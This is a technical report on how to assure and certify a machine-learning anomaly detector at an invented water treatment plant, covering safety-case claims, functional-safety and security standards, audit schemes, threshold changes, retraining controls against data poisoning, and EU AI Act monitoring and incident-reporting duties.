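AMLAS needs adjustment for an anomaly detector. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and left unsupervised tasks to future work. A detector that trains only on normal readings has no classes to balance, so its provider would instead have to show that the data cover every operating mode.

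The other adjustment is that the case for a security detector needs separate claims about people who try to defeat the detector. The robustness requirements in the car example cover rain, fog, glare and damaged signs. Paterson and colleagues want verification data gathered with an "adversarial mindset", but they mean difficult, realistic conditions, such as fog combined with low light.

UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, gives criteria for judging a case, whereas AMLAS guides developers through building one. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard does not prescribe what the case must look like. It also sets no pass mark for safety, so an assessor could not use it to decide whether 55% is enough.

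UL 4600 would help even less with attacks. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* excludes the details of information security, apart from a required security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. It does cover physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. The document describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and the same caution applies to AMLAS.

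### A short case for the water plant

The plant and the case below are invented. The case assumes that a mechanical limiter caps the dosing pump's flow whatever the controller commands, and that staff test the water by hand every hour. Bold type marks the claims that need robustness evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No customer receives an unsafe dose, apart from an accepted remaining risk | Claims 2 to 9 | Depends on the detector's role |
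| 2. The hazard analysis covers the ways an overdose can happen | Analysis reviewed by process engineers | Yes |
| 3. The limiter and the hand tests stop or reveal an overdose without the detector | Limiter test; hand-test records | Yes |
| 4. The installed detector is the one the testers attacked | Matching hashes | Yes |
| **5. False alarms stay within 0.1% as normal conditions vary** | 150 of 167,040 normal samples flagged over two months, in 41 separate alarms | Only for conditions seen in those months |
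| **6. The detector catches at least 80% of attacks that ignore it** | 54 of 60 | Yes |
| **7. It catches at least 70% of attacks by Attacker A** | 22 of 40 | No |
| **8. It still works when a sensor is faulty** | None | No |
| **9. Its alarms lead to a safe response, even when an attacker provokes them** | Timed drill for alerts; no tests of provoked alarms | Only for alerts |

If the detector were the only barrier, claim 1 would depend on claim 7, and the case would fail. Attacker A got 18 of 40 overdoses past the detector, including nine of the ten that built up over a day. Even meeting the 70% pass mark would not have been enough for this use, because up to three attacks in ten could still have reached customers.

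The case for using the detector as an extra warning is much stronger. In that role, it gives operators more time, but the limiter and the hand tests have to keep the water safe by themselves. The plant's limit alarms caught none of the 40 adaptive attacks, so the detector's 22 early warnings are a real gain. A missed attack leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without the detector, as long as nobody reduces the hand tests because the detector is there.

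The evidence does not support letting the detector stop the pump. Each of those 41 separate alarms could have interrupted dosing, and nobody tested whether an attacker could provoke more.

The assessor could therefore approve the detector only for raising alerts, and only on river water, with the limiter and hand tests in place. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) makes such restrictions one of the seven goals of its assurance method. A restriction is useful only if the plant can enforce it, for instance by physically disconnecting the detector's output from the pump.

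### Why a detection rate is not a failure probability

Engineers in the process industries have an established way to give a protective device credit. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed. IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. For a device that rarely has to act, the credit comes from its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed:

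risk reduction factor = 1 / PFD

The standards divide these factors into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 covers factors from 10 to 100, and each higher level covers factors ten times as large.

Suppose equipment faults would cause an overdose once in ten years without protection, and the plant's target is no more than one in 1,000 years. Protection must then reduce the frequency of overdoses by a factor of 100. The limiter fails on one demand in 50, so it provides a factor of 50. The detector missed 45% of adaptive attacks, and a provider might enter 0.45 as its PFD, which gives a factor of 2.2. Multiplying the two factors gives 111, so the plant appears to meet its target.

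The calculation is wrong because it combines a ten-year figure for equipment faults with a 45% figure for attacks. Nobody tested the detector on faults, so the calculation cannot count it as protection against them.

Using attacks throughout would not solve the problem. A worn valve coincides with a broken limiter only by chance, but an attacker can choose the overdose that the detector misses most often. If every attacker chose the day-long overdose, the miss rate would be nearer 90% than 45%. The frequency of attacks is also unknown, and could rise if people learned that one had worked.

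Multiplying the factors also assumes that the devices fail independently. Attacker A's false concentration reading breaks that assumption, because it causes the overdose and helps to hide it. A second detector that read the same five channels might miss the same attacks. Two detectors that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but up to 10% if they had the same weakness.

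IEC 61508 treats software differently from parts that wear out. A relay fails at random, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from records. A design mistake in software causes systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard controls these mainly by requiring stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). A detector's blind spot is much more like a design mistake than a worn relay. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above.

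Some researchers calculate failure probabilities for machine-learning components. Paterson and colleagues cite a safety-case template by Dong and colleagues that derives them from fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident. This is reasonable where testers can sample the conditions a component will meet, such as weather or equipment faults. The water plant could stage faults in proportion to how often they appear in its maintenance records, then use the results to argue that the detector deserves some credit for reducing risk. IEC 61511 would limit that credit to a factor of 10 if the detector ran on the ordinary control system rather than the separate safety system.

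ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on combining AI with functional safety. It classifies each use of AI by the AI's role in the safety function and, separately, by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. A detector that stops the pump as part of a safety function is in the most demanding group of uses. An alert-only detector fits a less demanding group, for AI that reduces risk somewhat but whose failure does not make the risk unacceptable. The water plant's evidence supports a role close to the alert-only one. The report's intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part specification, with one part covering requirements.

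Security standards for industrial control avoid the problem by not using failure probabilities for attackers. The IEC 62443 series defines security levels by the attacker's means and skill, from accidental misuse up to a well-resourced team. An assessor can treat the detector the same way, by recording which attackers it was tested against and giving it no numerical credit.

### Six questions for the assessor

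Asking these questions in order can save work. For example, if the plant runs a different version from the one tested, the answers about the test no longer matter.

1. **Is the tested version the deployed one?** The assessor should watch someone compute the hashes on the plant's own server. Installation can change a model. In the car example from Paterson and colleagues, the vehicle's software stores the network's weights less precisely than the development software, so engineers have to repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware. A version number without a hash is a bad answer, and so is an engineer's remark that the threshold has been "tuned" since.

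2. **Did the provider fix the alarm budget first?** A dated test plan should give the budget and explain how many alarms the operators can investigate. The assessor should be suspicious if the plan has no date, or if the budget is exactly the false-positive rate that the test produced.

3. **Did the testers try to win?** Good testers can describe their failed attempts and say what they would have tried with another month. The water plant's testers, who found their worst attack on day 14 of 15, could probably name several. A bad sign is a test in which the detector caught everything and nobody kept a log of the attempts.

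4. **Do the data come from this plant?** Schweighofer and colleagues report that some developers trained and tested a system only on data from the German-speaking countries, although they intended it for all of Europe. Others used filters to imitate operating conditions they had never recorded. For a detector, the equivalent bad answer is "a similar plant", with no comparison of the two.

5. **What happens after an alarm?** "The operator is notified" is a bad answer, because it does not say who acts, what they do or how long it takes. Report R1 counts an alarm as a catch if it comes at any time before the water reaches a customer, but operators need 20 minutes to respond. If four of the 22 alarms came in the last 20 minutes, only 18 of the 40 attacks (45%) were caught in time to protect anyone.

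6. **What remains when the detector fails?** The assessor should ask the plant to switch the detector off during a staged overdose and see what stops it. Buscemi and colleagues suggest related checks, including deliberate fault injection, redundant components and a way to hand control to a person. The answer is bad if the backup is another alarm that reads the same five channels, or a manual procedure that nobody has practised.

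An assessor should give the most weight to a bad answer to the last question. If other protection works, the assessor can restrict a weak detector to a minor role, but a strong test result cannot make up for having no other protection when the detector fails.

### What audit schemes check

Existing audit schemes cover many of these questions, though none that assessors can readily use was written for anomaly detectors in industrial plants. The catalogue that Schweighofer and colleagues describe, from TÜV AUSTRIA, has 13 sections on how the system functions, which follow its life from the definition of its task to the documentation for its users. They also list mistakes that auditors have found in practice. Several have close equivalents at the water plant:

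| Mistake found in audits | Equivalent for the detector |
|---|---|
| A simple rule could have done the task | Limit alarms would catch the same attacks |
| Developers ignored the risk of deliberate manipulation | The provider staged only attacks that ignore the detector |
| The test set was too small for a firm conclusion | Ten episodes support a claim about the day-long overdose |
| Developers ignored weak results in unusual cases because the overall score was good | The average of 55% hides the result of 1 in 10 |
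| Nobody logged when the fallback took over | The plant cannot say how often it ran without the detector |
| Nobody tested parallel safeguards separately | The limiter stops an overdose, and the detector gets the credit |

Schweighofer and colleagues do not say how often each mistake occurred, and they helped develop the scheme they describe. The list is still a useful set of warnings because most of the mistakes are easy to check for.

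The catalogue sets strict statistical requirements. In one example, the minimum accuracy is 90%. A system that gets 94 of 100 samples right does not pass, because so few samples cannot rule out luck, but one that gets 188 of 200 right, also 94%, does. The sampling method matters too. If 80% of a factory's parts are blue and the rest are red, a system that is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one has an accuracy of 80%. An assessor should be equally wary of an average over easy and hard attacks, which can hide failures on the hard ones.

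Auditors ask the developer to assess possible routes of attack, consider defences, and test the model with current attack methods suited to its use. The developer generally has to choose a measure of how large each change to the input is. Such a measure is poorly suited to plant data, so the water plant should argue for limits based on what the attacker can reach. Schweighofer and colleagues leave data poisoning to future work, which is a serious gap for any detector that retrains. Their scheme is not accredited, and its certificate does not replace the conformity assessment under the AI Act.

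Germany's Fraunhofer Institute published a broader catalogue in 2021, which Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues (2023) summarise in *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*. The assessor first estimates the risk in six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. The developer then sets objectives for each area where the risk is not low and shows how the system meets them. Finally, the assessor weighs all the areas together.

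Dropping low-risk areas from the assessment saves effort. Fairness, for example, hardly matters for a dosing pump. But a vendor who rated security as low risk would never have to produce adaptive tests, so the assessor should make that rating independently. Weighing the areas together is useful for a detector, because a change that improves one area can harm another.

Brunner and colleagues extend this approach and sort systems by how much a person controls them, from pure assistance to full autonomy. A detector that only raises alerts falls under pure assistance. One that stops the pump but lets an operator override it is two categories higher, so an assessor would have good reason to ask for more evidence about its false alarms.

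### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA hazard analysis, has criticised safety cases for this reason and argues that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, given its long service record.

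Schweighofer and colleagues saw the same bias in AI audits, where developers focused on examples that met their expectations and overlooked those where the model did badly. A detector's provider has a further incentive to overlook failures, because every attack the testers don't think of makes the detector look better.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on assurance methods, propose recording "defeaters", which are specific reasons a claim might be false, along with the evidence that answers each one. An unanswered defeater stays visible in the case. Independent reviewers can add defeaters that the case's writers missed, and the independent verification in AMLAS serves a similar purpose for test results.

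These measures probably help, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies and welcome independent ones, such as the safety case that Borg and colleagues built for an automatic braking system. A provider can also record only weak objections that are easy to answer. It is therefore better if the reviewer writes the objections, does not report to the detector's developers, and starts before the tests, when the provider can still change the plan.

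The water plant's case marks claim 3 as supported because the limiter passed its test. Suppose a reviewer asks about the test and learns that the engineers ran it only at full water flow. The limiter caps the amount of chemical added per minute, but the dose in each litre also depends on the water flow. At 40% of full flow, which is within the operating domain, a cap that allows exactly the maximum safe dose at full flow would allow 2.5 times that dose.

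Attacker A could then reach twice the safe limit whenever the flow fell to half or less, and only the hourly hand tests would protect customers if the detector missed the attack. Those tests could be enough, because an overdose that began just after one test would be found an hour later, leaving operators another hour before the water reached customers. The records would have to show that staff never skip a test, including at night. Lowering the cap would also solve the problem, but might leave too little chemical in the water at full flow. Until the plant has settled this, the assessor should withdraw the "yes" beside claim 3 and the approval of the detector as an extra warning at low flow.

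## Keeping the evidence valid after the detector changes

An assessor's approval applies only to the detector and plant that the testers examined, and both will change. Report R1 lists the changes that would invalidate it. But if the plant's operator had to repeat all 100 attack episodes and the 15-day search after every change, they would probably put off changes, including security updates. The operator therefore needs to work out which results each change affects.

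A result depends on the model, threshold, channels, plant conditions and attack that produced it. It can remain valid after a change that affects none of these.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All tests of the detector, with a new search for adaptive attacks | The limit-alarm baseline |
| New threshold | False-positive rate and the search for adaptive attacks | Fixed attacks, recounted from saved scores |
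| Replaced sensor | False-positive rate, faults in that sensor, and attacks on related channels | Attacks on unrelated channels, if normal scores have not shifted |
| New operating mode | False-positive rate and all attacks, in the new mode | Results for the old modes, if the model and threshold are the same |
| Software update | A comparison of old and new versions on stored recordings | All results, if every decision matches |
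| Newly published attack | That attack, adapted to the plant | Counts for the attacks already tested |

Retraining is the change that takes the longest to retest, because the testers adapted their attacks to the old model. If a retrained detector caught all 18 adaptive episodes that version 3.2 missed, it might be better, or attacks tailored to the old model might not work on the new one. To find out, the testers would have to search for new attacks against the retrained detector. A plant that retrained every month would spend about 15 of the month's 21 working days searching, so it would have to retrain less often or run a shorter search and say so in the report.

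Replacing a sensor can weaken a detector even if the software stays the same. In the two-channel example, the alarm sounds when pump speed and flow differ by more than 1. If a new flow meter reads 0.4 too low, the true flow can exceed its expected value by 1.4 before the alarm sounds. The alarm also sounds when the true flow is more than 0.6 below its expected value, so false alarms increase as well.

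If the provider adds a new operating mode by retraining the detector on data from both the old and new modes, the earlier results are no longer valid. The detector now accepts a wider range of readings as normal, which may make it worse at catching attacks in the old mode.

Comparing two software versions on stored recordings takes little effort, but it can only test changes to the detector's own software. An update to the pump's controller may change how the plant responds to false readings, which old recordings cannot show. The testers would have to repeat at least some attacks on the updated controller.

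A newly published attack can make the claim about Attacker A false, even though nothing at the plant has changed, because A could now use that attack. The old counts are still accurate, but the worst case may be worse than the one reported.

The testing requirements in prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, include a clause headed "Life cycle triggers". A provider should write its own list of triggers now and check it against the clause once the standard is final.

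### When operators raise the threshold

Version 3.2 raises about five separate false alarms a week. Staff who are tired of them may ask an engineer to raise the threshold, which takes a minute and seems harmless. These invented figures show what it could do:

| Threshold | Normal samples flagged per day | Caught: attacks that ignore the detector | Caught: attacks by Attacker A |
|---|---|---|---|
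| 10 (tested) | 2.6 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| 12 | 1.4 | 49 of 60 (82%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| 15 | 0.6 | 41 of 60 (68%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

At a threshold of 12, the plant has nearly half as many false alarms, but a catch rate of 82% is too low to support the provider's claim of 80% with the required 95% confidence. That takes at least 54 catches in 60, and losing even one of the detector's earlier catches would have left the claim unsupported.

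The last column is probably too optimistic because the testers designed those attacks to stay below 10. An attacker who knew the threshold was now 15 would design attacks to stay below 15 instead. In the two-channel detector, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 lets the flow reading disagree with the pump speed by 2 instead of 1.

The provider can recount detections this way only if the testers saved the scores and let each episode continue after the first alarm. Otherwise, nobody knows how high the score would have gone.

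If operators mute a noisy channel or delay the alarm until the score has stayed high for five minutes, the detector is as untested as if they had changed the threshold. With the delay, if five minutes spans ten samples, an attacker could avoid the alarm by exceeding the threshold for nine samples in a row, dropping below it for one, and starting again.

Forbidding all changes is unlikely to work, because operators who cannot quiet an alarm may ignore it. The provider could instead test two or three thresholds, report the results for each, and let operators choose among them. Any other threshold should need approval from a second person who has seen how it affects the detection rate. If even the highest tested threshold produces too many alarms, the cause may be a faulty sensor or a change in the plant, and raising the threshold further would hide it.

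### Watching for loss of validity

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, as pumps wear, sensors drift and the river changes with the seasons. Koistinen and colleagues found that recalibrating the threshold can bring false alarms back under control without restoring detection, so the plant should monitor the inputs, the alarms and the detection rate separately.

#### Inputs

Windmann and colleagues recommend checking for drift by comparing the distribution of each important reading across time windows, and calculating how much data is missing. One of the measures they suggest for comparing datasets is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

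D = the largest value of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

where F(x) is the share of readings at or below x. If 70% of flow readings were below some value during training and only 45% are below it this month, D is at least 0.25.

The usual significance test for D is a poor alarm for plant data. With 86,400 samples in each of two months, a difference as small as 0.7 percentage points would be significant. The test also assumes independent samples, but readings taken 30 seconds apart are not independent. A limit on the size of D, based on how much it varied between ordinary months, is a better alarm.

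Checking each channel separately also misses broken relationships between channels, so the plant should track the distribution of the anomaly score too.

#### Alarms

A rise in false alarms is easy to notice. If the detector's separate alarms occurred independently at the rate in Report R1, a week with 11 or more would happen by chance about once in 18 months. In practice, alarms tend to cluster, so the plant should use its own records to adjust the limit of 11.

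Too few alarms can be a worse sign. At the same rate, a week with no alarms would happen only about once every three years. The data feed may have failed, someone may have raised the threshold, or the detector may have learned to accept readings it used to flag. Operators are unlikely to complain about a quiet week, so the monitoring software should report it.

#### Staged attacks

Neither check measures the detection rate, because that requires attacks. The easiest test is to run the recordings of the 100 staged episodes through the installed detector each week. A frozen detector should catch the same 76 episodes every time, so any difference means that the model, the threshold or the way the software prepares the readings has changed.

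This weekly check can't show whether changes in the plant have affected detection, because it reuses the same recordings. Testers need to stage new attacks under current conditions, but a few attacks give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the rate for attacks that make no attempt to evade the detector had fallen from 90% to 70%, the detector would still have about a 15% chance of catching nine or more out of ten. Staging ten attacks a quarter would reveal a collapse quickly, but the plant might need a year's results to see a moderate decline.

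The testers should label every staged episode so that the plant can keep its readings out of the training data.

### Controlling automatic retraining

Automatic retraining needs controls against gradual poisoning, but some obvious controls do not work. In the earlier example, the attacker moved the learned average by 0.9 units a month, so a rule that rejected any retrained model whose average had moved by more than 1 unit since the previous month would not have stopped the attack.

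Comparing each new model with the last version that a person approved works much better. With the same limit of 1 unit, the attacker passes the first month at 0.9 and fails the second at 1.8. A slower attacker could still reach the full unit over a year, and could add another each time the plant approved a new baseline. Approval should therefore include a measurement that the attacker cannot falsify, such as checking the flow meter against a portable one.

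The comparison needs reference data that was recorded during a trusted period, is never used for training, and is stored where nobody on the control network can change it. The data should include attacks as well as normal operation. An attacker who wants to double the chemical dose has to make the detector accept readings from a doubled dose, however slowly they proceed. If the reference data includes such an overdose, the plant should not put a model into service that no longer flags it. This works only for the attacks in the data, so the provider should choose them from the hazard analysis and add new ones over time.

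Reference data also go out of date. After a valve replacement, a good new model may flag old recordings of normal operation, and an automatic check would then reject the model. Someone has to decide whether the plant has changed. They should see how far each channel has moved since the last approved version, which stored attacks the new model misses, and a maintenance record or other physical explanation for the change. If approvers see only a message that retraining has finished, they will probably approve every update.

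Two other controls are worthwhile. The plant can wait two months before training on new data, so that it can remove data from any attack discovered in the meantime, although the detector will then adapt more slowly. It can also run the new model beside the old one for a few weeks and review every sample that only the old one flags. The new model has learned to accept these samples, and they should include any that the attacker has been trying to make it accept.

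These controls make poisoning harder, but they do not replace the adaptive search, because even unpoisoned retraining can introduce a weakness that version 3.2 did not have.

### What counts as a substantial modification

In EU law, the main question after a change is whether it is a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4) of the AI Act. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

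For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The water plant's provider could use this exclusion by documenting the retraining schedule, the limits on how much the model may change, and the tests each new version has to pass. Stating only that "the model retrains monthly" would be a weak basis for the exclusion, because it does not determine how the changes may affect performance.

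A threshold change is harder to classify. Choosing one of several thresholds that the provider tested and documented is clearly a planned change. Raising the threshold to 15 when the provider tested only 10 is probably not, and it reduces the detection rate declared in the instructions for use, so there is a good argument that it affects compliance. An operator could reply that adjusting a setting is ordinary use.

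In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy points out that a deployer who makes a substantial modification can take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1). A plant that quieted its alarms might then be responsible for documenting and testing a detector it did not build.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, stresses that AI systems change frequently and notes that the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until those guidelines appear, the safest course is to list permitted changes in the technical documentation and treat any other change as a reason to reassess.

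The high-risk rules can also apply to a detector that predates them if its design changes significantly. Under Recital 177, such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to help identify situations that may create a risk or a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after release, and help the deployer monitor the system in operation.

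The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, gives more specific examples of events, including changes in sensor values, accuracy, security status and data quality. It also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, which is useful for a detector because a reading that stops varying can be a sign of an attack. The draft describes traceability as being able to tell from the logs whether the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. For the water plant, that means logging the hash of the model, the threshold, the score, any missing channels, and the name of anyone who changes a setting. With only a list of alarms, an investigator could not tell whether the detector's threshold had been 10 or 15.

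Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short to cover an attack that poisons a detector over a year. Where harm is irreversible, the draft standard requires keeping logs longer, until someone can identify and attribute the harm. A plant that retrains its detector should keep the training data and earlier models for at least as long as the logs.

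Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, following a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The European Union's Digital Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan, only three months before the high-risk duties begin for systems like the water-plant detector. The provider can already base its plan on input drift, alarm rates and staged attacks. The contract should require the plant to supply the data the provider needs for this monitoring.

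Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These include death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious incidents.

A missed attack probably still counts as an incident involving the detector, even though Report R1 had already listed a 45% miss rate for adaptive attacks, because the Act's definition includes incidents and malfunctions that lead to harm indirectly. It is less clear whether near misses count. The definition requires actual harm, but OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the Commission's draft guidance as also covering incidents that may cause harm. If an hourly hand test found an overdose that the detector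 had missed, the plant should treat it as a reason to retest the detector, even if nobody had to report it.

That draft guidance, from September 2025, also addresses overlaps with other EU reporting duties, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Article 73(9) narrows the reporting duty for some providers that already have equivalent duties, so a plant that built its own detector and reports under NIS2 should check which incidents it has to report twice.

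The starting date is also open to dispute. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements in Chapter III of the Act, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats both articles as applying from 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I. The water-plant detector falls under Annex III, and the rule that classifies it as high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027. Its provider could reasonably argue that the reporting duties also start then, but relying on that argument would be unwise if people had already fallen ill.

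After a serious incident, engineers will want to fix the detector immediately. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Automatic retraining could alter the detector overnight without anyone intending it, so the incident plan should begin by suspending retraining and copying the model, the threshold and the recent data.
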